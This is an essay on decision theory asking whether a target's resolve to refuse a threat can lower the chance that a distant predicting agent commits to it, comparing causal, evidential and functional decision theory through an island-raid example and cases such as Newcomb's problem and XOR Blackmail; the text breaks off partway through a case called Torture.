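# Can your own reasoning make it less likely that a distant agent carries out a threat?

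## Threats between agents who cannot communicate

Decision theorists, who study how an agent should choose when it is uncertain what its acts will lead to, disagree about threats at a distance. Someone who faces a threat can usually argue, bargain, call for help or retaliate. An agent can do none of these things if the possible threatener is too far away for any signal to pass between them before the agent must choose. The agent can only reason about what the other party wants, what that party expects, and whether it has decided to do any harm at all.

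Suppose a village stands on a remote island. Raiders may come by ship this year, and raiding captains on that coast want grain left out on the beach. The village's headwoman knows that a captain who is serious about getting grain will swear in front of his crew, before leaving port, to burn the village if he finds the beach empty. She doesn't know whether this year's captain has sworn such an oath. He is weeks away, she can't send him word, and she has to decide tonight because the grain takes days to carry down. She begins to settle on leaving nothing. Then she realizes that the captain knows the islanders well. If he is a good judge of her, he foresaw that she would leave nothing, so he had little reason to commit himself to a burning that would take effort and gain him nothing. As she becomes more resolved to leave nothing, her credence (her degree of belief) that he swore the oath falls.

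Nothing has reached the captain in the meantime, and whatever he did in port, he did weeks ago. On one view, the headwoman has only learned something about what he already did, and she should not count it in favour of refusing. Others hold that a lower risk of burning is a good reason to refuse, whatever made the risk look lower. She may also be fooling herself, if no captain can predict a stranger's thoughts closely enough for her resolve to be evidence about him.

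In general terms, the headwoman is the *target*, the agent who faces the threat and deliberates about whether to comply. The captain is the *distant agent*, who might make the threat and has no causal contact with the target while the target is deciding.

### What counts as a threat

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) defines a threat in a way that fits the captain's oath. Someone who makes a threat asserts that if the other party acts in a certain way, he will do something that he would by then plainly prefer not to do. Burning a village uses up the captain's powder and time, may lose him men, and puts nothing more on the beach. He therefore needs a way to bind himself in advance. Schelling's methods include staking one's reputation, signing a contract with a third party, and handing the decision to an agent who is paid to carry out the threat. Here, to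 *commit* means to bind oneself to harm the target if it refuses.

An offer also commits its maker to something he would rather avoid, but he has to do it only if the other side accepts. If the captain pledges iron tools in return for grain, he must hand over the tools when the headwoman agrees. When a threat works, she leaves the grain and he burns nothing. He has to carry out the threat only if she refuses, so whether he should commit to it depends heavily on how he expects her to answer.

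Schelling distinguished a threat from a warning, in which the speaker would have an incentive to act anyway. In his example, telling a trespasser that you will call the police is a warning, and telling him that you will shoot is a threat. The philosopher Martin Gunderson distinguished them by intention instead. *Threats and Coercive Diplomacy* (2018), an article on the ethics of threats between states, repeats his example of a dancer and his partner. If the dancer says he will accidentally step on her foot unless she keeps time, he is warning her, and if he says he will do it on purpose, he is threatening her. For the headwoman, incentive matters more than intention. A captain who has his own reasons to burn a village that leaves no grain will burn it whether or not he foresaw the empty beach, so her resolve would give her no reassurance about him.

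According to *Threats and Coercive Diplomacy*, a threatener must deliberately make the target aware of the penalty, so a target who merely overhears the plan has not been threatened. By that standard, an oath that the captain never announces is not a threat either. Whether to call it one is partly a question of wording. Schelling noted that a commitment can come before its announcement. In that case, the commitment alone changes the threatener's incentives, and the announcement is in effect a warning about them. The captain's oath can therefore lead him to burn the village even if he never tells anyone about it.

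It is still unclear why anyone would make a silent commitment. Schelling thought that the other party normally has to hear of both the threat and the commitment behind it. A racketeer, for example, cannot sell protection to a customer who is never at home. A silent oath can get the captain grain only if the headwoman works out for herself that it may exist. In the cases Schelling studied, a person can forestall a threat by showing obstinacy or disbelief before the other side commits. The headwoman cannot show the captain anything, so her obstinacy can protect her only if the captain expected it.

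Schelling requires that the threatener would rather not carry out the harm, but the philosopher Robert Nozick pointed out that a person can make a threat while secretly hoping that the victim will resist. *Threats and Coercive Diplomacy* answers that the reluctance need only be convincing, even if it is feigned. This answer helps little with a silent commitment, where there is no audience to convince. The target then has to ask what the distant agent really wants, because an agent that enjoys causing the harm may inflict it even on those who comply.

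### Three probabilities

When people ask whether refusal makes a threat "less likely", they may have any of three probabilities in mind:

- the probability that the distant agent commits;
- the probability that it carries out the harm, given that it has committed and the target has refused;
- the probability that the harm happens.

If the harm can come about only through a commitment, a simple product connects them. With a vertical bar for "given":

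P(harm | refuse) = P(commit | refuse) × P(carry out | commit and refuse)

Those who think that refusal protects the target are making a claim about commitment, namely that P(commit | refuse) is lower than P(commit | comply). They need not suppose that a captain who has sworn and then finds the beach empty will relent. (Why he would go through with a threat that has already failed, when both sides would by then prefer to drop it, is a question about the distant agent's motives.)

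If compliance always averts the harm, refusal cannot make the harm less likely than compliance does, because P(harm | comply) is already zero. A headwoman whose only aim was to keep the village from burning would therefore always leave the grain. But refusal might reduce the danger that comes with refusing, perhaps enough that she would do better to run the risk than to give up the grain. Whether she should refuse then depends on which probability of commitment she should use to compare the two options, and the main theories of rational choice disagree about that.

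### Causal, evidential and functional decision theory

Two standard cases show the difference. In Newcomb's problem, which Nozick published in 1969, an agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take only the opaque box or take both. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already put the million in the opaque box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and has left it empty if she expected the agent to take both.

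The other case is a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of oneself. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), by Yudkowsky and Soares, describes a version in which an agent and her twin sit in separate rooms and each choose to cooperate or defect. The agent knows that her twin reasons exactly as she does. Each receives $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives $1,001,000 and the cooperator nothing. These are the same four payoffs as in Newcomb's problem, where cooperating corresponds to taking one box and the twin's choice corresponds to the prediction. The philosopher David Lewis argued in 1979 that a dilemma of this kind is a Newcomb problem for each player.

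The theories differ over how to use *conditional probability*. The probability of a state S conditional on an act A, written P(S | A), is the probability that both hold divided by the probability of A, provided that A has some chance of happening. It measures how strongly A would indicate S, whether or not A causes S. In Newcomb's problem, the probability that the opaque box is full is 0.99 given that the agent takes only that box and 0.01 given that she takes both, although her choice has no effect on what the box contains.

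An agent who follows *evidential decision theory* (EDT) weighs outcomes by these conditional probabilities and chooses the act that would be the best news. Taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both is worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000, so she takes one box. In the twin case she cooperates, because her cooperating is strong evidence that her twin cooperates too.

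An agent who follows *causal decision theory* (CDT) chooses the act whose causal effects are best in expectation, holding fixed whatever her act cannot affect. Let p be her probability that the opaque box is full. Taking it alone is worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is, so she takes both. She defects against her twin for the same reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Causal Decision Theory* distinguishes efficacy from auspiciousness. On this view, a good decision aims to produce a good outcome, not just evidence of one. Causal decision theorists grant that people who take one box end up richer, but reply that this is an unusual case in which the predictor rewards irrational choosers.

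Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed *functional decision theory* (FDT). An agent who follows FDT treats her choice as the output of a fixed decision procedure and asks which output would be best, given everything that depends on that output. The predictor has in effect worked out the same procedure in advance, so when the agent imagines a different choice, she also imagines a different prediction. Her expected payoffs in Newcomb's problem are the same $990,000 and $11,000, and she takes one box. She also cooperates with her twin. Unlike a follower of EDT, she ignores any correlation that does not run through a decision procedure. Her reasoning requires an awkward kind of supposition, because she must imagine that a fixed procedure gives an output it may be logically unable to give. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that no satisfactory account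 of such suppositions exists yet. Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher critical of the theory, asks why they need them, when the agent could simply suppose that she is the kind of agent who makes this choice.

### How a distant choice can depend on one's own

This can help the headwoman only if her choice and the captain's are connected. *Evidential dependence* exists when the target's choice changes the probability that the target should assign to the distant agent's choice. *Logical dependence* is stricter and exists when both choices follow from the same computation, or when one agent computes what the other will do. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate it with two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Someone who sees one add 6,288 and 1,048 and show 7,336 can be nearly certain that the other will show the same answer for that sum, even if the machines differ in design and neither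 affects the other. If both calculators happen to be pink, their colours have no such connection, because if the owner of one had bought it in green, the other would still be pink.

*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) sorts decision problems into "twin" and "predictive" dilemmas, based on the two ways logical dependence can arise.

In a twin dilemma, two agents are linked because they reason alike about the same problem and so tend to reach the same answer. They need not be copies in every respect. *Notes on can you control the past*, a commentary on an essay about such cases, points out that it is much easier to find another creature that makes the same choice in one limited problem than one that matches everything you do. The match does not have to be perfect either. Topper uses a prisoner's dilemma that pays 7 each for joint cooperation, 4 each for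 joint defection, and 10 and 1 when one player defects alone. If the other player makes the same choice 80% of the time, an FDT agent expects 5.8 from cooperating and 5.2 from defecting. Cooperation loses its advantage once agreement drops to 75%.

In a predictive dilemma, the two agents may reason differently. One uses a model of the other to predict its choice, then acts on that prediction. Newcomb's predictor need not think like the person in front of the boxes, as long as she can tell what that person will do. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the model as the agent's twin inside the predictor's mind. The dependence between the two agents' choices weakens gradually as the model becomes less accurate.

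Prediction fits the captain's case with little adjustment. He has watched islanders for years, and he decides whether to swear based on what he expects the headwoman to do. Sceptics strongly question whether people ever predict one another well enough, or reason enough alike.

Similarity fits less well, because the target and the distant agent face different choices. In the dilemma against a copy, both players apply the same reasoning to the same question. Here, the headwoman is deciding whether to leave grain, while the captain is deciding whether to swear an oath. Even if he thought exactly as she does, her answer would not determine his. It is also unclear which way their choices would be correlated. A stubborn headwoman who knows that the captain was raised as she was might conclude that he is also stubborn, and therefore likely to swear an oath.

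The headwoman's reasoning is again evidence about the captain's if both of them choose general policies about threats. Suppose each asks how anyone should act in every situation of this kind, as threatener or as victim, and their shared reasoning leads to a rule of neither making threats nor yielding to them. That rule covers both roles, so if the headwoman arrives at it, that is evidence that the captain did too. Similarity can also help less directly, if the captain predicts what she will do by asking what he would do in her place.

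### The example in numbers

A version of the case with definite numbers makes it possible to compare the theories. The harm costs the target 100 units of whatever it values, and meeting the demand costs it 20. The target knows what the demand is. The distant agent can be of three kinds, to which the target gives these credences:

| Kind of distant agent | Probability | When it commits |
|---|---|---|
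| Responsive | 0.30 | Only if it predicts that the target will comply |
| Unconditional | 0.02 | Whatever it predicts |
| Neither | 0.68 | Never |

A responsive agent predicts either choice correctly 95% of the time. If the target is going to comply, a responsive agent therefore foresees this and commits in 19 cases out of 20. If the target is going to refuse, it wrongly expects compliance, and commits, in 1 case out of 20. The target's choice has no bearing on which kind of agent it faces. Any agent that has committed always carries out the harm after a refusal, and none inflicts it after compliance or without having committed. The target's losses are then as follows:

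| | Distant agent has committed | Distant agent has not committed |
|---|---|---|
| Target complies | 20 | 20 |
| Target refuses | 100 | 0 |

A target who complies loses the 20 even if no commitment was made. Neither complying nor refusing is therefore better in both cases, whereas in Newcomb's problem taking both boxes yields $1,000 more whatever the predictor did. So even an agent who cares only about causal effects must assign a probability to the commitment's existence.

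The example has two versions. In the *no-message* version, the target hears nothing and only reasons that a threat may exist, which is the headwoman's position on the night she decides. In the *message* version, the target learns for certain that the distant agent has committed, but not whether that agent is responsive or unconditional. On the island, a trader in a faster ship brings news of the oath but cannot get back to the fleet in time with an answer. A responsive agent tries to predict what the target will do from reasoning alone in the no-message version, and what the target will do after hearing the news in the message version.

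## The causal view: your reasoning is news, not influence

Causal decision theorists can accept that the headwoman's credence in the oath should fall as her resolve hardens. But they deny that she has made the village any safer, because nothing she thinks tonight can affect the captain. It doesn't matter that the oath lies in the past, since a captain deciding right now, beyond the range of any signal, would be equally beyond her influence.

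In *Decision and Foreknowledge*, Gallow uses a simple case to show where causalists think EDT goes wrong. An agent may take one of two boxes, Lefty or Righty. A reliable predictor put $100 in both boxes if he expected her to choose Lefty, and $10 in both if he expected her to choose Righty. Choosing Lefty is therefore good news, and a follower of EDT would pay up to $90 to do it. A friend who could see into the boxes would think that money wasted, whichever sum he saw, because both boxes always hold the same amount. According to Gallow, the agent controls what she has reason to believe about the boxes and mistakes this for control over what is in them. He proposes asking how each option would look to someone better informed.

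A sailor who was in port with the captain would be such a person. If he saw the captain swear, he would want the headwoman to leave the grain, since refusing would then cause the burning. If he saw no oath, he would want her to keep the grain. He would give the same advice however resolute she was, because her resolve is only a clue to whether the captain swore, which he already knows.

### The formula, and a probability that moves

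In the version of CDT due to David Lewis, which Arntzenius (2007) sets out in *No Regrets*, the agent first lists the causal situations she might be in. Each situation K fixes how outcomes depend on what she does. She then weighs the value of an act A in each situation by her credence in that situation:

U(A) = Σ P(K) × V(A and K)

The probability P(K) is unconditional, because the act cannot change K. EDT would put P(K | A) in its place.

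In the numerical example, the distant agent either has committed or has not. You lose 20 in both situations if you comply, and an expected 100 × P(commit) if you refuse, so CDT recommends refusing whenever P(commit) is below 0.20.

This might suggest that the target's thoughts about itself drop out of the calculation, but they don't. The target is unsure what it will do, and its overall credence in a commitment is an average over the two possibilities. Let p be its credence that it will refuse. In the no-message version, the probability of a commitment is 0.035 if the target is going to refuse (a twentieth of the 0.30 for responsive agents, plus 0.02 for unconditional ones) and 0.305 if it is going to comply. So:

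P(commit) = 0.035p + 0.305(1 − p) = 0.305 − 0.27p

This is below 0.20 when p is above about 0.39. So according to CDT, a target should refuse if it thinks it is fairly likely to refuse, and comply if it expects to comply. Philosophers call this *decision dependence*. It does not show up in Newcomb's problem, where CDT gives the same advice whatever the agent expects to do.

### Deliberation as repeated updating

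The target learns about itself as it deliberates, so it may revise its first calculation. In *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation* (1990), the philosopher Brian Skyrms treated deliberation as a loop. The agent starts with a probability for each act. It calculates the expected utility of each act, then averages these, weighted by the acts' probabilities, to get the expected utility of the *status quo*. It then becomes somewhat more inclined towards any act with a higher expected utility than the status quo. This new inclination is evidence about what others have predicted, so the agent revises its credences and calculates again. The loop stops when another round would change nothing.

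Fusco, in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, lists several rules that Skyrms considered for the size of each step. One of them uses a constant k, and the larger k is, the more slowly the agent moves. If only refusal beats the status quo, by an amount c, the rule is:

new p = (k × p + c) / (k + c)

Suppose k is 10 and the target starts undecided, with a credence of p = 0.5 that it will refuse. Its credence in a commitment is 0.17, so refusing has an expected loss of 17, against 20 for complying. The status quo, an even mix of the two, has an expected loss of 18.5, which is 1.5 more than refusing. The target therefore raises p to 0.565, and its credence in a commitment drops to 0.152. Refusing now looks better than before, so the next round raises p to 0.64 and lowers the credence in a commitment to 0.132. A target that starts at p = 0.3 moves toward complying instead, because refusing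 looks slightly worse than complying at first and worse still with each round.

| | Starting at p = 0.5 | Starting at p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Credence in a commitment at the start | 0.17 | 0.224 |
| Expected cost of refusing at the start | 17 | 22.4 |
| Cost of complying | 20 | 20 |
| Where deliberation leads | Refusal | Compliance |
| Credence in a commitment at the end | 0.035 | 0.305 |
| Expected cost of refusing at the end | 3.5 | 30.5 |

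Both end points are stable. A target that is sure it will refuse expects to lose much less by refusing, and one that is sure it will comply expects to lose less by complying. In between, at about 0.39, the expected losses are equal and the target could stay undecided, but the slightest lean toward either option would move it to that end point.

Deliberation does not always settle on a definite act. In "Death in Damascus", a well-known case from Allan Gibbard and William Harper, a traveller must go to Aleppo or Damascus while Death waits in whichever city he predicted she would choose. The surer she is of going to Aleppo, the better Damascus looks, and vice versa. Arntzenius regards this instability as a serious problem for CDT, and he developed a deliberational theory to escape it. In his theory, deliberation can end in a mixture, with the traveller equally confident of going to either city.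 On Fusco's reading, Arntzenius thinks that decision theory should recommend such states of credence rather than acts. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, objects that in many of these cases the proposal relies on a wrong way of calculating expected utility. He tentatively prefers a version by the philosopher James Joyce, in which deliberation runs a similar course. Joyce holds that an agent should not act on an assessment until it has used all the freely available evidence about what its acts would cause, including its own inclinations. (Some philosophers argue that enough self-knowledge of this kind would lead EDT to the same answers as CDT.) The dispute over mixtures matters less for the threat, where each stable end point is a definite act.

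### Why a lower credence is no achievement

The target that ends in refusal expected to lose 17 by refusing when it began deliberating, and 3.5 when it finished. The causalist holds that deliberation changed the target's estimate but not the danger itself. Both before and after deliberation, refusing would lead to a loss of 100 if the distant agent had committed and no loss if it had not. The estimate fell because the target learned that it is the sort of target that responsive agents usually leave alone.

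A target that ends up complying has also chosen well given its beliefs. It thinks there is a 69.5% chance that nobody has committed and that it is giving up 20 units for nothing, but a 30.5% risk of losing 100 is worse than a certain loss of 20. Even so, targets that refuse lose only 3.5 on average in this example. Causalists explain this gap as they explain why people who take one box in Newcomb's problem end up richer. Refusers did better because responsive agents had mostly not committed against them, and a complier who switched at the last moment would still face any commitment already made.

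Arntzenius adds an argument about learning. His small version of Newcomb's problem replaces the $1,000 with a guaranteed $1 and the million with a possible $10, and the predictor is 90% reliable. EDT values taking one box at $9 and taking both at $2. But the agent knows that if she saw the contents, she would value taking both at $1 more than taking one, whatever she saw. Arntzenius thinks a rational agent should not be able to foresee that evidence will shift her evaluations in a particular direction. She should trust the advice of a better-informed friend who shares her values, and her better-informed future self is like such a friend.

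CDT passes this test in Newcomb's problem because an agent's present credence in a state equals the average of the credences she expects to have after learning more. The same applies to the threat. Suppose a target is 30% confident that it will refuse, and is about to learn whether the distant agent has committed. The target thinks there is a 22.4% chance that the agent has, in which case refusing would lose it 100, and 0 otherwise. On average, it therefore expects to estimate the loss from refusing at 22.4 once it learns the answer. CDT's estimate is already 22.4, while EDT's is 3.5, which the target can expect to revise upwards.

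### When the news of the commitment arrives

In the message version, the target knows that the distant agent has committed, so P(commit) is 1 whatever the target expects itself to do. The target loses 100 if it refuses and 20 if it complies, so a target that follows CDT complies.

The target can still learn from reflection which kind of agent it is likely to face. If the target is sure to comply, the chance that the committed agent is unconditional is 0.02 out of 0.305, or about 7%. If the target is sure to refuse, the chance is 0.02 out of 0.035, or about 57%, because a responsive agent would have committed only by misreading the target. But both kinds carry out the harm after a refusal, so this information is irrelevant to the target's choice.

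A distant agent that knows its target follows CDT can predict that the target will comply once the news arrives, so it has good reason to commit to the threat. Causalists reply that, before the distant agent made its prediction, CDT would have recommended that the target bind itself to refuse, since doing so could still have had an effect then. Functional and updateless theories differ from CDT on whether the target should now act as if it had bound itself, which is a question about policies.

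### A bet that CDT pays to lose

Causalists can say that the unlucky complier made the best of a bad situation. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) devised a case where that reply is much harder to give, because the agent could walk away and lose nothing.

A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. Her prediction is right with probability 0.75, and both of them know this. Any box he buys holds the $3 with probability 0.25, so on average he gets back $0.75 and loses $0.25. Under EDT, he should buy nothing.

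According to CDT, he should buy a box. The seller predicted at most one purchase, so at least one of the boxes is full, and the buyer's credences that each box is full must add up to at least 1. His credence is therefore at least 0.5 for one of the boxes. A full box contains $3 and each box costs $1, so he expects to gain at least $0.50 by buying that one. The trouble is that he values the box using his credence from before he considers that he is choosing it. Once he has paid, he agrees with the seller that it is probably empty.

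A second version turns the expected loss into a certain one. On Monday, after making her prediction, the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. The buyer can't commit to refusing on Tuesday, and he knows that if the sale goes ahead, he will buy a box and lose $0.25 on average. A buyer who follows CDT therefore pays the fee, although he could turn down both offers and keep all his money.

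The seller needs only a slight edge in prediction, which matters because some causalists may doubt that anyone could predict the buyer well. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in the unpredicted box, and CDT will still recommend a purchase that loses money on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program that plays rock-paper-scissors against people and had reportedly won 61% more rounds than it lost. Tossing a coin would protect the buyer if the seller couldn't foresee the result, but standard CDT never strictly prefers tossing a coin to simply choosing. The seller could also watch for a coin and empty the boxes if she saw one.

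### What a causalist can say in reply

Decision dependence lets CDT take account of evidence that the buyer's simple calculation left out. Fusco uses it to answer a different challenge, from Adam Elga and Arif Ahmed. Elga argued that no way of supposing an act lets CDT give the right answers both to a bet on the laws of nature and to a Newcomb problem built on the same laws. His proof assumes that the agent has the same credences in both choices. Fusco replies that the agent may start with the same credences but hold different ones when she acts, because learning what each option pays changes what she expects to do, and therefore what she thinks the predictor foresaw.

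One of Fusco's illustrations has the same structure as the no-message threat. A predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if she foresaw that you would stay there tonight, or $15 in Secaucus if she foresaw that you would take the free bus there. If you start out 75% confident of staying, the expected prize is $7.50 in Hoboken and $3.75 in Secaucus, so Skyrms's rules lead you to stay and collect the smaller prize. Fusco would also permit the trip. Her test is *ratifiability*, meaning that an act must still look at least as good as its rivals as you become certain of doing it. Staying and going both pass, as do refusal and compliance in the threat, so a target that starts at p = 0.3 may resolve to refuse even though compliance looks better until p reaches 0.39. Her version of CDT therefore permits the target to make either choice from any starting point, but doesn't favor one over the other.

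Neither approach solves the buyer's problem. As he leans towards one box, the other looks better. Once he is sure he will buy nothing, he expects both boxes to be full, so buying one looks better. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that none of his three options is ratifiable unless he can randomize. If deliberation leaves him equally inclined towards each box, he still expects either one to be worth $0.50 more than buying nothing, and he loses money whenever the seller can foresee how he breaks the tie.

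Gallow defends CDT in cases of foreknowledge, where an agent learns about the future because future events caused the news. In one case, an oracle tells a pauper that he will survive tomorrow's battle. Armour would cost his life's savings and raise his chance of survival from 10% to 90%. Under CDT, with the values Gallow assigns, the pauper should buy the armour if he is more than 20% confident that he will buy it, and save his money if he is less confident. Gallow thinks this is a flaw in CDT, since an option should not become permissible merely because one expects to take it. But he holds that CDT is right about what each choice accomplishes. If the pauper buys the armour, it very probably saves him, and if he doesn't, it would have been a waste. By the same reasoning, CDT can be right about the effects of refusing in both of the target's end states and still be wrong to let the target's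 starting point decide between them.

His definition also shows a limit of the causalist's case. If the captain had learned from a true oracle that the beach would be empty, the headwoman's refusal would have helped cause his decision not to swear, and under CDT the lower risk would count as an effect of refusing. Her refusal has no such influence on a captain who merely judges character well.

Other repairs change CDT itself. It could evaluate whole plans in advance, which would save the buyer Monday's fee but wouldn't prevent the loss on a single sale. Oesterheld and Conitzer also consider a buyer who holds a range of probabilities and judges each option by the probability that is worst for it. Since either box might well be empty, he buys neither, and he can still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The same caution would make a target give in to threats more readily. If its range for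 P(commit) ran from 0.035 to 0.305, it would judge refusal by the 0.305, expect to lose 30.5, and pay the 20.

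## The evidential view: lower probability given refusal is reason enough to refuse

Evidentialists grant that nothing the headwoman does tonight can affect the captain, but they still think she should refuse. If she leaves the beach empty, he probably never swore the oath, and if she puts out grain, there is a fair chance that he did. For an evidentialist, that difference in probability is reason enough to refuse, whatever explains it.

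The philosopher Richard Jeffrey gave this view its classic statement in *The Logic of Decision*. He treated acts and states of the world alike as propositions, so an agent can ask the same questions about "I refuse" as about "the captain swore": how probable is it, and how welcome would the news be? In the notation used above for CDT, the value of an act is:

V(A) = Σ P(K | A) × V(A and K)

Evidential decision theory weights each situation K by its probability given that the agent performs the act. Arif Ahmed, a leading defender of the theory, summarizes it in *Evidential Decision Theory* (2021): "Do what you most want to learn that you will do."

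### Why the evidence might be enough

Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, reject EDT but explain its appeal clearly. On their account, someone who wants to know how well she would do by refusing should look only at the possibilities in which she refuses. She should therefore use P(commit | refuse) as the probability of a commitment, because any other figure includes cases where she did something else.

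In the numerical example, a causalist target that is 30% confident of refusing has a credence of 0.224 that the distant agent has made a commitment, and uses that figure to work out the expected harm from refusing. But 0.2135 of it comes from cases in which the target complies, and only 0.0105 from cases in which it refuses. An evidentialist will ask why the danger to compliant targets should count against refusing. The causalist will answer that the target doesn't yet know whether it will comply or refuse.

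Ahmed sees no reason to give causation this special role. An option can indicate a good outcome by causing it or by being a symptom of it, and Ahmed treats both the same way. He also rejects the idea that choices come from a part of the agent that intervenes in the world without being subject to it. On his view, our decision-making is as open to outside influence as our digestion. Schwarz counts EDT's simplicity in its favour, since a theory with no separate notion of influence has less to explain.

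Joe Carlsmith gives a different defense of the view in his essay *Can you control the past?*. As DiGiovanni (2026) reports in *How to not do decision theory backwards*, Carlsmith accepts that deciding is in some sense about making a difference. But if physics fixes both the past and the future, he thinks it is no stranger to see yourself as making a difference to the past than to the future. A causalist can reply that acts still affect only the future, even if physics fixes everything.

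### Before any news arrives

In the no-message version, the probability of a commitment is 0.035 given refusal and 0.305 given compliance. The expected losses are:

- refuse: 0.035 × 100 + 0.965 × 0 = 3.5
- comply: 0.305 × 20 + 0.695 × 20 = 20

EDT therefore recommends refusal for every target that has some chance of refusing, however small. By contrast, deliberation under CDT led a target that started at p = 0.3 to comply.

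The 0.305 figure doesn't affect the decision, because compliance means a loss of 20 whether or not anyone has committed. The decision depends only on whether P(commit | refuse) is below 0.20. In this example, if responsive agents were merely guessing and committed half the time, the probability would be 0.17 whatever the target did. That is still below 0.20, so both theories would recommend refusing.

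Prediction makes more of a difference when the demand is smaller. If complying meant a loss of only 10, a target facing guessers should comply, since refusing has an expected loss of 17. If the target instead faces responsive agents who are right 95% of the time, refusing has an expected loss of 3.5, so EDT recommends it. EDT favors refusing whenever their accuracy is above about 73%.

Evidentialists also argue that targets should refuse because those that refuse lose much less on average than those that comply. The corresponding argument about Newcomb's problem is that taking one box foreseeably brings a better return, so an agent who can foresee this should take one box. Schwarz, in *Why ain'cha rich?*, says this is the only argument for taking one box that Ahmed discusses at length in an earlier book.

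Causalists attribute the gap to what responsive agents had already done. They reply that the argument assumes what is in dispute, that an agent should care about the probability, given each act, that nobody has committed against her. Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024) argue more broadly in *Winning isn't enough* that the advice to choose whatever performs well offers very little guidance, because people first have to settle what good performance is. DiGiovanni favours EDT, but defends it on other grounds.

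### After the trader lands

In the message version, the probability of a commitment is 1 given either act, so EDT, like CDT, recommends complying and losing 20 rather than refusing and losing 100. If the trader brings his news between Monday and Tuesday, the headwoman who would have left the beach empty on Monday should start carrying grain down on Tuesday.

Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, defends this kind of answer with a case of ordinary blackmail. You have committed an indiscretion that would ruin you if it came out, and paying $1 once will keep it secret. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay. This blackmailer has already approached you, so you can no longer choose not to be blackmailed, even though blackmailers may tend to leave alone people who would never pay.

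So EDT's answer depends on what the target has already learned, which gives the target a reason to avoid learning of a threat. Suppose the headwoman knows that a trader will bring word of any oath, and that she would comply on hearing it. A responsive captain foresees this 95% of the time, so the probability of an oath is 0.305. She hands over the 20 if she hears of one and keeps the grain otherwise, for an average loss of 6.1. If no trader can reach her, she refuses and loses 3.5 on average. As a follower of EDT, she would give up as much as 2.6 units to keep the trader away.

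Isaacs and Levinstein discuss a version of Newcomb's problem with the same feature. The experimenters will reveal what is in the opaque box unless the agent pays them $1. She knows she would take both boxes once she knew the contents, and that the predictor will have foreseen this, so under EDT she should pay. Isaacs and Levinstein don't regard this as the worst case for EDT, since the dollar prevents a later choice she already thinks is a mistake. She would rather bind herself to take one box, if she could.

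The headwoman might be able to bind herself, perhaps by wrecking the carts that carry the grain. If the captain can foresee that too, EDT recommends wrecking them even after he has sailed, because doing so would be evidence that he saw no point in swearing. CDT recommends wrecking them only while that could still affect what he does.

### XOR Blackmail

Critics of EDT often use a letter about termites, which looks like a threat at first. Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein introduced the case in 2015, and Soares and Levinstein (2017) retell it in *Cheating Death in Damascus*. A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A greedy but honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true. He also predicts, accurately, whether she would pay him $1,000 on receiving a certain letter. He sends the letter only if exactly one of two things holds:

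- the house has no termites and she will pay;
- the house has termites and she will not pay.

In logic, "XOR" means "exactly one of the two". The letter states this rule, and the statement is true because the predictor follows the rule.

| | She would pay | She would not pay |
|---|---|---|
| No termites | Letter | No letter |
| Termites | No letter | Letter |

Suppose the letter has arrived and the predictor makes no mistakes. If the homeowner pays, the house has no termites and she loses $1,000. If she doesn't, it has termites and she loses $1,000,000. EDT therefore recommends paying.

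Paying doesn't change whether the house has termites, though. Suppose one house in a hundred has them. A homeowner who would pay gets the letter whenever her house is sound, and loses $1,000 each time. When her house has termites, she gets no letter and loses $1,000,000. Her average loss is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990. A homeowner who would never pay gets the letter only when her house has termites, and her average loss is $10,000. Both have termites equally often, but the one who would pay loses $990 more on average.

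Before the letter comes, her willingness to pay has no connection with the state of her house. The predictor creates the connection by choosing which combinations of facts will bring a letter. By paying, she confirms that she belongs in the upper left of the table, where she could have arrived only with a sound house. Soares and Levinstein call the correlation spurious, and think that EDT's failure to recognize it is a fatal flaw. (They prefer this case to older ones partly because the "tickle defence", on which an agent's awareness of her own motives removes the correlation, does not help with it.)

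Despite its name, XOR Blackmail involves no threat in Schelling's sense. The letter writer hasn't committed to doing anything if the homeowner refuses, and he has no power over the termites. He only gives her bad news in a form that makes paying look attractive. The captain, by contrast, predicts what the headwoman will do and uses that prediction to decide whether there will be any danger. Her refusal is therefore evidence about how the harm itself would arise, while the homeowner's refusal is evidence only about which of two unrelated facts led to her getting the letter.

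The case also differs from the message version of the threat. There, complying really does avert the harm, and CDT recommends it too. In XOR Blackmail, paying averts nothing, and CDT recommends keeping the money. (So does FDT, because what the homeowner's decision procedure settles is whether she gets a letter, and not whether she has termites.)

### Managing the news

David Lewis had made the general complaint in 1981, charging that EDT recommends "an irrational policy of managing the news" and "commends the ostrich as ...". Gallow explains in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News* that causalists object because an act can bring good news about the world while making the world worse than the alternatives would.

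Isaacs and Levinstein think Lewis was right about EDT but chose the wrong example. He used Newcomb's problem, but other theories also recommend taking one box there, for reasons that have nothing to do with receiving good news. So the recommendation can't show that EDT is at fault. They wanted a case without an exotic predictor where only EDT goes wrong.

In a case called Torture, captors toss a fair coin to decide whether to free John unharmed (heads) or torture him (tails). Before he learns the result, they put him through two rounds in a cell. In each round, a light flashes green for heads or red for tails, with 90% accuracy. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to rig the device so that any later flash is also red. After each round, the captors erase his memory of it. John is certain that he would make the same choice every time he saw red.

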